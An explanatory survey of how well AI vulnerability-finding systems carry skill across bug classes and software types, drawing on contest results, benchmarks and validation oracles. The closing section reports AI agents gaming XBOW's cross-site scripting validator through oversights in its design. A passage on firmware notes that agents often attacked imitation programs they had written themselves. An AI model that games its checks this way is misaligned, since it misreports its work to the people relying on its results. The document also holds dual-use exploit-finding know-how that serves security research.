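# Transfer of AI vulnerability-finding skill across bug classes and software types

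## Bug classes, software types and three meanings of transfer

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to steal data, take over a machine or stop a service. Security researchers have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and running automated tools on it, and since 2024 they have also used systems built on large language models (LLMs). Google's Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a database library written in C. The finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, built systems that found planted flaws in C and Java projects. XBOW, an agent from a company of the same name, reported flaws in live websites through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for bug reports. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, dates the first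 agents that found and validated real vulnerabilities without human intervention to the middle of 2025.

These results come from different kinds of flaw in different kinds of software. Transfer is the extent to which performance on one kind carries over to, or predicts, performance on another. Big Sleep found a memory error, and many of the contest's flaws were memory errors too. Websites can have other kinds of flaw, such as showing one customer's invoices to another. It is not yet known whether a system that is good at finding memory errors will also be good at finding flaws like that, and the question is harder to answer because people mean several things by "transfer".

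### Five bug classes

A bug class is a group of vulnerabilities with the same kind of underlying mistake. The usual labels come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list that the MITRE Corporation maintains for the US government. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes a weakness, a condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, from a vulnerability, which is one instance in one product. A separate list, CVE, covers vulnerabilities. PentesterLab's *CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration)* gives the example of CVE-2021-44228, the 2021 flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, which is an instance of CWE-917, expression language injection. CWE contains over 900 weaknesses, according to *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), but this section needs only five broad classes.

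A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not. If a C programmer reserves 64 bytes for a file name and copies the name in without checking its length, a longer name overwrites the adjacent memory, which is called a buffer overflow. Another memory-safety bug is a use after free, in which the program keeps using memory it has already given back. Java checks array bounds while the program runs, so these bugs occur mostly in C and C++.

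In an injection flaw, the program interprets untrusted input as code, a query, a path or a command. In SQL injection (CWE-89), the standard example, a login form might paste the user's name straight into a database query, so that a name with a quotation mark in the right place changes what the query does. In cross-site scripting (XSS, CWE-79), the input runs as code in a web page. In path traversal (CWE-22), the input changes a file path, so that a request for `../../secrets.txt` reaches a file outside the folder the program is supposed to expose. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* traces all of these to one pattern, in which poorly checked input reaches a sensitive function.

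An authentication flaw (CWE-287) occurs when a system fails to establish correctly who a user is, as when a server accepts a login token without checking its signature. An authorization flaw occurs when the server identifies the user correctly but fails to enforce what that user may see or do. For example, a customer changes the invoice number in a web address from 1041 to 1042 and reads a stranger's invoice. The cause is typically a missing check rather than a visibly dangerous line of code, so *VULPO* (2025), a paper on training models to detect vulnerabilities, calls such flaws "omission-based".

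A logic flaw is behaviour that runs without error but breaks a rule the application was meant to enforce. For example, a shop might let a customer apply the same discount code twice. Recognising this as a flaw requires knowing the shop's policy on discount codes, which may not appear anywhere in the code. Authors use the term differently, however. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) has a category for "logic errors" that includes integer overflows, memory leaks and infinite loops, so a high score in that category is not evidence that a model can find flaws like the one in the discount code example.

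The boundaries between bug classes are not sharp. MITRE lists chains in which one weakness causes another, such as an integer overflow that leads to a buffer overflow (CWE-680), and concedes that weaknesses "defy strict categorization along only one characteristic". More important for transfer, the CWE view that MITRE designed for researchers largely leaves out how a weakness is detected and where in the code it appears. Two flaws with the same CWE number can therefore take quite different work to find. Published results on improper access control (CWE-284) support this. In *VULPO*, every model evaluated did poorly on it. *Routing Ceilings Are Domain-Independent* (2026) used different CWE-284 cases, and the model Gemma-4-31B detected 100% of them with no worked examples in its prompt. At least one of these results, and quite possibly both, is a poor guide to access control in general.

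### Fuzzing, and what it can see

Much automated bug finding relies on fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other alarms. According to the documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer for C and C++, an engineer first writes a harness, a small function that accepts an array of bytes and passes it to the chosen part of the software. The fuzzer repeatedly calls the harness with altered copies of sample inputs, and keeps any copy that makes the program execute new code. A sanitizer is code added to the program that stops it and reports when a defined kind of error occurs. Without one, a C program that reads one byte past the end of an array will often keep running with no visible sign of the error.

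LLVM's toy example shows why keeping useful inputs works so well. The target function crashes only on inputs that begin with "HI!". Random guessing would produce those three bytes about once in 16.8 million tries. But each correct character reaches a new branch of the code, so the fuzzer can keep an input that starts with "H" and build on it. In the sample log, the last progress line before the crash is for run 1,832. The method has also been very productive at scale. CNCF's *Fuzzing Handbook* credits OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, with finding more than 36,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by August 2023.

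The same design explains why fuzzing finds mainly crashes in code that parses input. LLVM recommends its fuzzer for libraries that take small inputs and handle each in under 10 milliseconds, such as format parsers, compression code and regular expression matchers. It warns against targets that keep significant state from one run to the next, and a web shop consists largely of such state, such as accounts, sessions, baskets and a database. Sanitizers also miss many of a web shop's errors, because a request that returns a stranger's invoice produces an ordinary page. Engineers can add checks for more kinds of error, and *SoK*, a study of the AI Cyber Challenge (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports that two finalist teams improved the sanitizers for Java. But someone must still define each error in advance, which is far easier for a write past the end of a buffer than for a discount applied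 twice.

### One class in different software

Software type, the kind of program being examined, is separate from bug class. For example, path traversal occurs in both libraries and live websites, but finding it involves different work in each. Several of the contest's path traversal flaws were in Commons Compress, a Java library for reading and writing archives. The competing systems had the source code and a ready-made harness, and had to build a malicious archive whose entries escape the target folder. This was difficult because the path was disguised; Zhang and colleagues mention challenges that hid it behind URL encoding, Unicode normalization or symbolic links. On a live website, a bug hunter usually has no source code and must find an address that serves files, perhaps log in first, guess how the server filters dots and slashes, and infer from the responses whether the attack has worked.

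The grid below sets class against software type and marks where each of the three main bodies of evidence chiefly lies.

| Bug class | C library or program | Java library | Web application with source code | Live web service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety | Big Sleep; AI Cyber Challenge | – | – | – |
| Injection | – | AI Cyber Challenge | – | XBOW's bug bounties |
| Authentication | – | – | – | – |
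| Authorization | – | – | – | – |
| Logic | – | – | – | – |

The evidence from Big Sleep is one natural memory bug in a C library. The AI Cyber Challenge used planted flaws in C and Java projects, and XBOW found flaws in websites whose code it mostly could not see. The grid is a simplification, because the contest covered 34 CWE types and some of its Java flaws, such as infinite loops, fit none of the five classes. Still, Big Sleep and XBOW differ in bug class, software type and access to source code, so a difference in their results could not be attributed to any one of these.

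### Level, prediction and cause

"The skill transfers" can mean three things. Let *a* be a system's score on bug class A and *b* its score on class B.

The level claim is that a system with a high *a* also has a high *b*. Testing it requires only one system and a threshold for "high" that is set in advance. The prediction claim is that, across a group of systems, those with a higher *a* tend to have a higher *b*, so their ranking on A can be used to forecast their ranking on B. The causal claim is that an intervention that raises *a*, such as training on more examples of A, also raises *b*.

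None of these guarantees the others. All systems might do very badly on B but still rank in the same order as on A, so prediction would hold and level would fail. Or newer models might beat older ones on both classes because their developers trained them on more of everything. Prediction would then hold, but a laboratory that trained a model only on memory bugs might see no gain on web flaws.

The opposite case, in which level holds and prediction fails, occurred in the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams earned points for proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), which are inputs that demonstrate that a flaw is real. Six of the seven finalists earned a fair number of points in both languages, so the level claim holds for them at a modest threshold. But their ranking in one language did not predict their ranking in the other. The table gives the PoV points that Zhang and colleagues report, with each team's rank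 among the six.

| Team | C points (rank) | Java points (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 52.6 (1) | 27.0 (3) |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 49.1 (2) | 21.1 (5) |
| Shellphish | 31.4 (3) | 16.5 (6) |
| Trail of Bits | 31.0 (4) | 21.3 (4) |
| Theori | 22.7 (5) | 31.6 (1) |
| Fuzzing Brain | 22.6 (6) | 29.7 (2) |

Among six of the seven finalists, the two teams that ranked lowest in C ranked highest in Java. Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is about −0.5. Including the seventh finalist, Lacrosse, which came last in both languages after its system crashed, brings the correlation to roughly zero, so choosing a system for Java by its C ranking would have been no better than choosing at random.

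Six or seven systems are very few, though, and their scores reflect more than skill. Theori's system largely stopped scoring after the fourth of seven phases, and several C projects full of flaws that are easy to find by fuzzing came up from the third phase onward. Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every challenge from one Java library, Apache POI, which held 7 of the 23 Java flaws. So Theori's C score and Team Atlanta's Java score are both probably too low, and correcting them would bring the two rankings closer together. Zhang and colleagues say that a high score shows that a design worked, but that they cannot tell from a low score whether a system was weak or broken. This favours the level claim, which depends only on the successes, over the prediction claim, which also needs the failures to be meaningful.

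Causal evidence of transfer requires an experiment that changes the system. *Peer Pressure* (2026) comes close to providing it for software type. The paper trained detectors on vulnerable web code and tested them on applications absent from their training, some in other programming languages. Their mean balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on vulnerable and on safe code, where guessing gives 50%) was 68.0% on path traversal, 64.7% on XSS and 61.7% on missing authorization. These scores show modest transfer between applications within a bug class. But guessing is an easy baseline to beat, and a causal claim requires comparing each detector with itself before training. The paper also did not test transfer between bug classes, which would require, for example, training on memory bugs and measuring the change in accuracy on authorization flaws.

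### Which part of "the AI" has the skill

In each of these claims, the score belongs to a system with two parts, the model and the scaffold. The scaffold is everything around the model: the tools, prompts and control code. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* that a bare LLM takes one prompt and returns one response, whereas an agent runs in a loop in which the model picks an action, the scaffold executes it, and the result goes back to the model. They write that the range of available tools largely determines which security tasks the agent can address.

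Both the model and the system around it matter. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) held the written procedure constant and changed the model. Four models followed the same instructions for finding flaws in the Linux kernel, and between 5.54% and 20.19% of their runs were fully correct, meaning that they named the right class of flaw in the right place. The AI Cyber Challenge came closer to holding the model constant and changing the system. About 94% of the finalists' spending on LLMs went to Anthropic and OpenAI, but their proof-of-vulnerability (PoV) totals ranged from 1.5 to 79.6 points, largely because some systems kept running and others did not. Trail of Bits deliberately avoided the most expensive reasoning models and finished second overall.

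It is easy to credit the model with work that the scaffold did, or that a person did. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight small models a function from the operating system FreeBSD that contains a buffer overflow, and all eight spotted it. But he had already cut the function out of the code base and told the models that the data came from the network. The test concerns recognition, with the search already done. (Fort writes for AISLE, a company that builds such scaffolds, and his conclusion is that the scaffold is where the advantage lies. The conclusion may well be right, but the interest is plain.)

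The model transfers more easily than the scaffold. The same model can read both C code and web applications, but much of a scaffold for memory bugs is specific to memory bugs. Four of the contest's finalists gave their models written guidance on how to exploit particular CWE types. Anthropic's scaffold for Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model it announced in April 2026, used AddressSanitizer, the standard detector of memory errors, to tell real bugs from false leads. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect authorization flaws, such as one user being able to open another user's invoice, so somebody would have to build a substitute before the same model could check its guesses about authorization in the same way.

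## Locating and reaching a flaw: which steps different bug classes share

Nie and colleagues describe security work as a procedure in which analysts inspect evidence, form hypotheses, call tools, interpret the output and revise their plans. Before AddressSanitizer or a similar tool can help settle whether a guess about a bug is right, a system has to choose where to look, form a hypothesis about what is wrong there, and reach the suspect code with the right input while the program is in the right state. If two bug classes share one of these steps, there is some reason to expect a system that does it well for one class to do it well for the other.

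### Two invented flaws

Suppose a C library reads photo files. A photo can carry a caption, which the file stores as a length followed by the text. The parser reserves 256 bytes for the caption and then trusts the length it finds in the file:

```
length = read_length(file)
copy length bytes from file into caption    # caption holds 256 bytes
```

The second flaw is the earlier invoice example, now written as code. The web application checks only that the visitor has logged in:

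```
require_login()
invoice = find_invoice(number_from_address)
return invoice                              # no check of who owns it
```

A reader can find both flaws by data-flow tracing, which means following a value from where it enters a program to where the program uses it. In the parser, the length travels from the file to the copy instruction. In the web application, the number travels from the address to the database, and the invoice travels back to the visitor. In both cases, the reader must know what each call does and notice any checks along the way.

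In the parser, the trace and the number 256 are enough to prove a flaw, because no program should write past the end of a buffer. In the web application, the trace is not enough, because a correct program could produce the same one. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar invoice example and points out that the same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents.

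### Choosing where to look

Locating a flaw starts from a body of code, or from the list of addresses a website exposes, and should end with a short list of places worth reading closely. For memory-safety bugs, a system can often search for a name such as `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking its length, but a missing ownership check has no name to search for.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBench*, measured this difference in firmware, the software built into devices such as routers. They gave agents only the CVE number of a known flaw. The agents had to obtain the firmware, find the vulnerable program inside it, run that program and trigger the flaw. The test set held ten each of buffer overflows, command injections and authentication bypasses. For identifying the vulnerable program and the cause, agents averaged 7.09 points out of 15 on the buffer overflows and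 3.14 on the authentication bypasses. He, Wu and colleagues explain that agents could search for the name of a copying function, whereas a missing check leaves no text to search for. Part of the gap also arose because agents obtained the firmware more often for the overflows, in 73% of runs, and could not look for the flaw without it.

The alternative to searching for a pattern is to read everything. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 disclosed access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications. The applications had a median of 220 routes, a route being an address pattern together with the code that answers it. An agent with the simple instruction to audit the whole application found 3 of the 30 flaws. It could take 200 turns but took 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it had declared itself finished. When a scaffold first listed the routes and then had the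 same model read them one at a time, the model found 18. Most of the undirected agent's misses were therefore failures of coverage. (The model was MiniMax-2.5. A stronger model might need less direction, but Duarte and colleagues did not run one undirected.)

Coverage of this kind should carry over between bug classes, since a scaffold can list routes without identifying the flaws on them. Duarte and colleagues ran their full scaffold unchanged on synthetic web programs with injection flaws. Its score was the share of vulnerable cases it flagged minus the share of safe cases it flagged, so guessing would score 0 and a perfect result 1. It scored 0.43 on the Python programs, better than every other tool they ran, and 0.37 on the Java programs. In Java, it flagged all the vulnerable cases but also 62% of the safe ones. The Java result shows that the scaffold can reach injection flaws, but it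 is much weaker evidence that the scaffold can tell them from safe code.

### Forming a hypothesis

A hypothesis turns a suspicious place in the code into a testable claim. For the parser, the claim is that a caption length above 256 makes the program write outside its buffer. For the invoices, it is that a logged-in customer can fetch someone else's invoice. Both claims pair a rule that should hold with an input that would break it, but the rules differ in how widely they apply. The buffer rule is the same in every C program, and the rule that input must not alter a database query is the same in every web application, whereas the rule about who may fetch an invoice is specific to one application.

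Tools with fixed rules fail at this point, so their success on injection doesn't predict success on authorization. CodeQL, which traces data flows using prewritten rules, scored 0.49 on the Java injection programs, the highest of any tool in the comparison, but found none of the 30 access-control flaws. Semgrep, another rule-based analyzer, produced 6,398 reports on the same applications, and none described the flaw in question.

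A language model can do better because it can infer the rule from the code. In the full version of Duarte and colleagues' scaffold, the model reads a route and lists the properties it should guarantee, such as sending an invoice only to the account that owns it. The model then finds the code meant to enforce each property and tries to describe a request that the code would accept but the property forbids. This raised the number of flaws found only from 18 to 19, but it cut the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77. Many of the remaining reports were still wrong. A model acting as verifier confirmed 51% of a sample, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample.

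The scaffold missed 11 flaws. It never listed the vulnerable route for three of them, and for the other eight the model read the right code but did not report the flaw. Replacing MiniMax-2.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 recovered none of the three missing routes. On the 27 routes the scaffold had listed, Sonnet 5 reported 22 flaws and MiniMax-2.5 reported 19, a difference small enough to arise between repeated runs of one model.

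The wording of the question can also matter. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) describes a model that was given an endpoint's code and reported no authorization flaws when asked for them. When asked instead whether anything restricted the deletion that the endpoint performs, it pointed to the relevant condition in the code. This single example suggests that a model can have the facts needed for a hypothesis and still not form one.

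Forming hypotheses remains useful even when a system knows the flaw in advance. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Cve2PoC, a system that writes working demonstrations of published flaws. Before it writes any code, its planning part uses the flaw's description and the source code to work out what kind of attack is possible and by what route. On 387 flaws in packages from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, Cve2PoC succeeded 82.9% of the time with the planning part and 53.7% without it. Removing that part also changed the typical failure from a bug in the demonstration code to an attack that could not have worked.

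### Reaching the suspect code

The last step takes a hypothesis and a running copy of the software and should produce an input or series of actions that makes the suspect code run under the right conditions.

For the parser, nearly all of the work is in constructing the file. The library may reject any file with the wrong opening bytes or a wrong checksum, and it may read captions in only one variant of the format. A system has to work backwards from the copy instruction to find these conditions, then write a file that meets them all while declaring a caption length that is too long. Some of the AI Cyber Challenge's tasks were hard for this reason. Most failed attempts are stopped by a check before they reach the copy instruction. But the parser keeps no state between files, so a failed attempt has little consequence and a fuzzer can make many thousands of them.

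For the invoices, the input is trivial: an ordinary address with an ordinary invoice number in it. Most of the work is setting up a test in which that invoice belongs to another customer. The system needs two customers, an order by one of them so that an invoice exists, and a login session for the other. It also needs their roles, because an accountant may be entitled to read every invoice. Barach (2026) notes in *AuthProbe* that a malicious request of this kind is byte-for-byte identical to a legitimate one, so skill at constructing unusual bytes doesn't help. Barach's scanner acts under at least two identities, records which objects each of them owns, and then requests one identity's objects while logged in as the other.

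The two examples are deliberately pure cases. An injection flaw behind a login page can require both an account and a carefully built string, and a memory-safety bug in a network server may appear only after a particular sequence of messages. So whether reaching a flaw requires accounts or state depends on both the bug class and the type of software.

### What the software type changes

A system with the source code can find that the invoice code lacks an ownership check without running anything. If it is testing a black box, a running service whose code it cannot see, it must infer from the responses which users should have access to which data. Barach's scanner gets the list of addresses from an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of a service's interface that an outsider may not have. Without the photo parser's source code, a tester has to read machine code instead, but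 can still run the parser on test files and watch for crashes.

Whether someone has prepared the target also matters. A ready harness lets a system start from a function call. In the firmware test nothing had been prepared, and the main obstacle was getting the real service to run. Agents averaged 3.7 out of 20 points for that stage, even counting only the best of each agent's three attempts. In 45.3% of the 450 runs, they gave up on the real program and attacked an imitation they had written.

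Only 16 runs triggered a flaw in the real firmware. Six triggered command injections in one router, six bypassed an access control in one router operating system, and four triggered buffer overflows in three other routers. Agents succeeded as often as they did with the first two classes because those two targets were relatively easy to run. For this small group of successes, the difficulty of running the device seems to have mattered more than the class of flaw.

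Web applications add a further complication because they usually consist of several services, such as a web server, a database and perhaps a separate login service. Memory bugs can occur in such arrangements too. One of the buffer overflows was in a program that receives its requests through a router's web server. One agent recognized this arrangement, sent the program requests in the form it expected, and triggered the overflow. Another run found the right program and the right cause, but treated the program as a standalone web server and could not get it working. Experience with memory bugs in parsing libraries would not have helped much with that problem.

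He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, built a system called TAILOR around these differences. It sends each known flaw to a workflow for either local programs or web applications. The web workflow sets up the necessary accounts, sessions and roles before any attack begins. When they ran ten web flaws through the workflow for local programs, TAILOR reproduced two. In ten other runs, they kept the web workflow but removed the state preparation and the planning based on it, and TAILOR reproduced five. Both tests used only flaws that the full system had already reproduced, so some failures on a second run would be expected by chance, and the true effects are probably smaller than these figures suggest.

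### Reproducing known web flaws

In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the fullest breakdown of these steps for web flaws. They first compared 20 agents on 16 features, such as tool use and session management, using three known flaws as test cases. They then ran the best three (OpenHands, SWE-agent and CAI) on 80 known flaws from open-source web projects, pairing each agent with three different models. They tested setting up the application, locating the flaw and writing an exploit separately, giving the agents correct answers to the earlier stages. In an end-to-end test, the agents received only the source code and the CVE description and had to complete all three stages. They could use the command line but not a browser.

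The best combination, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 10% of the flaws on a single attempt and 22.5% within three attempts. The table shows its results by type. The number of flaws of each type is calculated from the published percentages. Among these types, prototype pollution lets input change properties that all objects in a JavaScript program share. Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) makes a victim's browser send a request the victim did not intend. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) makes a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses.

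| Type | Flaws | Application set up | Right file located | Exploit triggered the flaw | End to end, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution | 8 | 75% | 88% | 50% | 63% |
| CSRF | 5 | 80% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Path traversal | 11 | 45% | 82% | 27% | 36% |
| XSS | 19 | 21% | 53% | 11% | 16% |
| SSRF | 13 | 15% | 31% | 8% | 15% |
| Remote code execution | 12 | 8% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
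| SQL injection | 12 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A separate test on 12 SQL injection flaws suggests that the agents struggled with logging in rather than with understanding SQL injection, which is among the best-documented types of flaw. When the researchers supplied a valid login token, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 67% of the flaws. It triggered 50% when it had to log in by itself and 8% when it had no information about logging in. Averaged over all nine combinations of agent and model, the corresponding figures were 50%, 28% and 3%. Liu and colleagues summarize the effect of incomplete authentication information as a fall of over 33.3%. In the averages, the drop from 50% to 28% is a relative fall of about 44%.

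So one obstacle in that test was reaching the vulnerable code as a logged-in user, which has little to do with SQL injection itself. It was probably not the only obstacle, since the agents also failed to name the right file for any of the SQL injection flaws, which required no login. The study shows how much login and setup matter for web flaws in general, but none of the seven types is an authentication or authorization flaw, so it did not test whether agents can recognize a missing ownership check.

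Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering one because a CVE description usually gives the type of flaw and often the affected component, so much of the work of choosing where to look and forming a hypothesis is already done. But reproduction can also require setting up the application, which a bug hunter who starts with a live website or a ready harness doesn't have to do. A low end-to-end success rate in a reproduction test therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what the same system could discover elsewhere.

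Results from 2026 are much higher. Cve2PoC reproduced 54.3% of 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python projects, using environments that others had prepared. TAILOR, which builds the environments itself, reproduced 93 of 157 web flaws, or 59.2%. These included 24 of 31 XSS flaws, against 3 of 19 in the 2025 study. The numbers do not form a clean trend, because TAILOR was tested on different flaws and had a newer model, a larger budget and a browser. Still, it removed several obstacles that had stopped the earlier agents, and most of its remaining failures (52 of 88, web and non-web together) occurred while it was building the environment.

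TAILOR also reproduced 11 of 16 flaws labelled improper access control (CWE-284) and 6 of 8 labelled improper authorization (CWE-285), not far below its rate for XSS. Known authorization flaws therefore no longer look especially hard to reach once a scaffold prepares accounts and roles. TAILOR did worse on non-web flaws, reproducing 19 of 43. However, 31 of those 43 came from a collection of 89 in which an earlier system had failed on 79, so the lower rate should not count as evidence that non-web flaws are harder.

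Cve2PoC's results on npm packages are more direct evidence about whether performance on one bug class predicts performance on another. Liu and colleagues compared it with another system, CAI. Cve2PoC did better on prototype pollution, command injection, code injection and flaws that make text matching extremely slow, where it scored 89.5% to CAI's 50.9%. On path traversal it scored 46.2% to CAI's 71.2%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to CAI's specialized security tools. Choosing a system based on the other four classes would therefore have meant choosing the worse one for path traversal, even though both ran on the same model and were tested on the same type of software.

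### The steps by bug class

In the table below, "shared" means a system can do much the same work for every bug class, and "specific" means the work for one class is of little use for another. The labels are judgements based on the evidence above, and they are least certain for logic flaws, which none of these tests measured separately.

| Step | Memory-safety | Injection | Authentication and authorization | Logic | Mark and reason |
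|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Code that parses input or copies memory | Code that passes input to a query, command, page or file path | Every route, including those with no visible check | Every workflow with a rule to break | **Partly shared:** systematic coverage carries over, but searching for risky function names does not |
| Reading code and tracing data | From input to a memory operation | From input to the sensitive operation | From the user and the requested object to the access decision | From user actions to the result | **Shared:** the same reading skill serves all classes, though it proves less where the rule is local |
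| Forming a hypothesis | Rule known in advance | Rule known in advance | Rule often inferred from the application | Rule inferred from the application or its documents | **Partly shared:** the form of the claim is common, but the source of the rule differs |
| Building the input | Malformed bytes that pass earlier checks | A string that survives filtering | An ordinary request, or a missing or altered credential | Ordinary requests in an unintended order or number | **Specific:** skill with file formats is of little use when the request is ordinary |
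| Preparing accounts and state | Often none for a library, more for a server | Often a login | Often two or more identities, with known roles and objects | A workflow brought to the right stage | **Specific:** ownership tests need several identities, while many parser bugs need none |
| Getting the target to run | Harness, program or device | Library or full application | Usually a full application | Usually a full application | **Partly shared:** the work carries over within one software type, but much less between types |

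## Confirming a flaw: crashes, planted markers and intended rules

After a system reaches the suspect code, it still has to establish whether the flaw is real. An oracle is any procedure that makes this decision, such as a program that watches for crashes, a second language model or a person who reads the report. If the oracle is cheap to run and rarely wrong, a system can succeed even when most of its guesses are bad, because it can make thousands and keep the few that pass. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched the operating system OpenBSD this way. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a way to crash OpenBSD machines remotely that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

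Most authorization and logic flaws lack the reliable, easy-to-run oracle that memory-safety bugs have. This lack may limit transfer more than any difference in how well a model analyzes the two kinds of code.

### How false alarms outnumber real flaws

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 candidate flaws, of which 20 are real. Its oracle accepts 95% of the real ones (19) and 1% of the false ones (about 10), so precision, the share of accepted reports that are real, is about 66%. If the oracle instead accepts 10% of the false ones (98), precision falls to about 16%, even though the system proposed the same candidates.

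In general, if there are *r* real candidates and *w* wrong ones, and the oracle accepts a share *a* of the real and a share *e* of the wrong, then

precision = *ar* / (*ar* + *ew*).

Because *w* is usually far larger than *r*, precision depends heavily on *e*. Reducing *e* from 1% to 0.1% in the example would raise precision from 66% to 95%. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

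The oracle also determines whether extra guesses are worth making. Suppose the system now proposes 10,000 candidates and only 40 are real, since later guesses tend to be worse. With the 1% oracle, it reports 38 real flaws and about 100 false ones, so someone has to read about 138 reports to find the 38. With an oracle that never accepts a false candidate, the extra guesses take computing time but no human attention.

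A system could therefore guess equally well about memory and authorization flaws and still have a quarter of the precision on authorization, purely because a weaker oracle checked those guesses. A good record on memory bugs is also little evidence that a model can tell a real authorization flaw from a harmless design choice, because the model can rely on AddressSanitizer to confirm whether a suspected memory bug is real.

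### Oracles in order of what they must know

The oracles in this table range from those that require no knowledge of the application's purpose to those that require a great deal.

| Oracle | Input | Accepts the flaw if | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (C) | An instrumented program and a test file | The program makes an error of a listed kind | Real errors that don't matter for security | Errors of any other kind |
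| Hooks on dangerous functions (Java) | A program, a list of functions and a test file | The test file controls what a listed function does | Programs meant to open any file a user names | Dangerous functions missing from the list |
| Browser check for injected scripts | A web address, sometimes with a login session | The script runs on the target's site | Scripts that pass through a gap in the check | Scripts that need an action the browser doesn't perform |
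| Secret marker | The text an attack has retrieved | The text contains the secret | Markers that the user was entitled to read | Flaws that expose no secret |
| Comparison of two accounts | Requests from both accounts and a record of who owns what | One account obtains the other's object | Sharing that the application permits | Roles or actions the two accounts don't cover |
| Written or inferred rule | The rule and the application's behaviour | The behaviour breaks the rule | A rule that is wrong or too strict | A rule that nobody wrote or inferred |

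AddressSanitizer tracks which bytes a program may use and leaves forbidden gaps around blocks of memory. In the photo parser described earlier, the 257th byte of an overlong caption would land in a gap, and the program would stop and report where the error occurred. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects other operations that the C language leaves undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. The sanitizer has to suit the error. In the AI Cyber Challenge, only one finalist caught an integer overflow that AddressSanitizer could not detect. AddressSanitizer also misses some memory errors. If the caption were one field in a larger record, AddressSanitizer would miss an overflow into the next field because no gap would separate the two.

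Within their scope, these tools very rarely report an error that did not happen. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 bugs Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6 and reported to Mozilla were real. After several hundred runs of Mythos Preview on the video library FFmpeg, they had not yet seen a false positive. They concentrated on memory bugs partly because these are easy to check. Their other three reasons are that critical software is often written in C and C++, that the remaining bugs in such heavily audited code are hard to find, and that their team knows memory errors well. So memory bugs are prominent in Anthropic's results partly because Anthropic could check them easily.

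Even for memory bugs, a sanitizer doesn't show whether an error matters. In an earlier post on Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe how the model criticized, deduplicated and ranked the crashes before people validated each one. Checking crashes can take longer than finding them. Anthropic says Claude had found fifty more candidates in Firefox by the time its researchers had validated and filed the first bug.

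Buffer overflows are not the main concern in Java, so an oracle must detect other events. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, uses hooks, which are pieces of code that run whenever the program calls a chosen function. A hook on the function that starts other programs can flag cases where the test input determined which program starts. Such hooks extend fuzzing to command injection, path traversal and similar flaws. Zhang and colleagues call many of these Java flaws "logical vulnerabilities", but most of them involve a specific dangerous call that a hook can monitor, unlike a flaw such as a discount being applied twice.

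### XBOW's validators

A tester usually cannot instrument the program behind a live website, so the oracle has to work from outside it. XBOW calls its oracles validators. Some are ordinary programs and others use a language model, according to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, which describes the work behind its HackerOne reports.

Dolan-Gavitt, who was building XBOW's agents at the time, argues that wherever possible, the agent should supply a specified kind of evidence for a vulnerability and ordinary code with no AI should check it. He reports that language models produce very many false positives when asked whether a vulnerability is real, and that letting them run commands does not solve the problem. One agent tried to read a server's password file but read the one on its own machine instead, because of a mistake with quotation marks.

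For SQL injection, the agent must supply two requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and one that makes it pause for five. The validator sends both itself and measures the difference in response time. For cross-site scripting, the agent supplies a web address, which the validator opens in an automated browser to check whether a dialog with the expected message appears on the target's site. The agent can adapt its evidence to the site, for example by encoding a request in the format the site expects, but the test of success stays fixed. Older scanners lack this flexibility because their attacks follow fixed patterns.

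The test has to be well designed because agents find ways to pass it without finding a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt describes three cases with the cross-site scripting validator. In one, the validator did not check the type of address it received, so an agent submitted an address that was itself a script. In another, XBOW had switched off a browser protection that keeps websites from interfering with each other, and an agent exploited this by rewriting the browser's history. In the third, XBOW had allowed a message in the browser's log to count as evidence. Once an agent has found such a gap, it can pass any number of false candidates through it. The earlier arithmetic, which treats false acceptances as accidents at a fixed rate, does not account for this.

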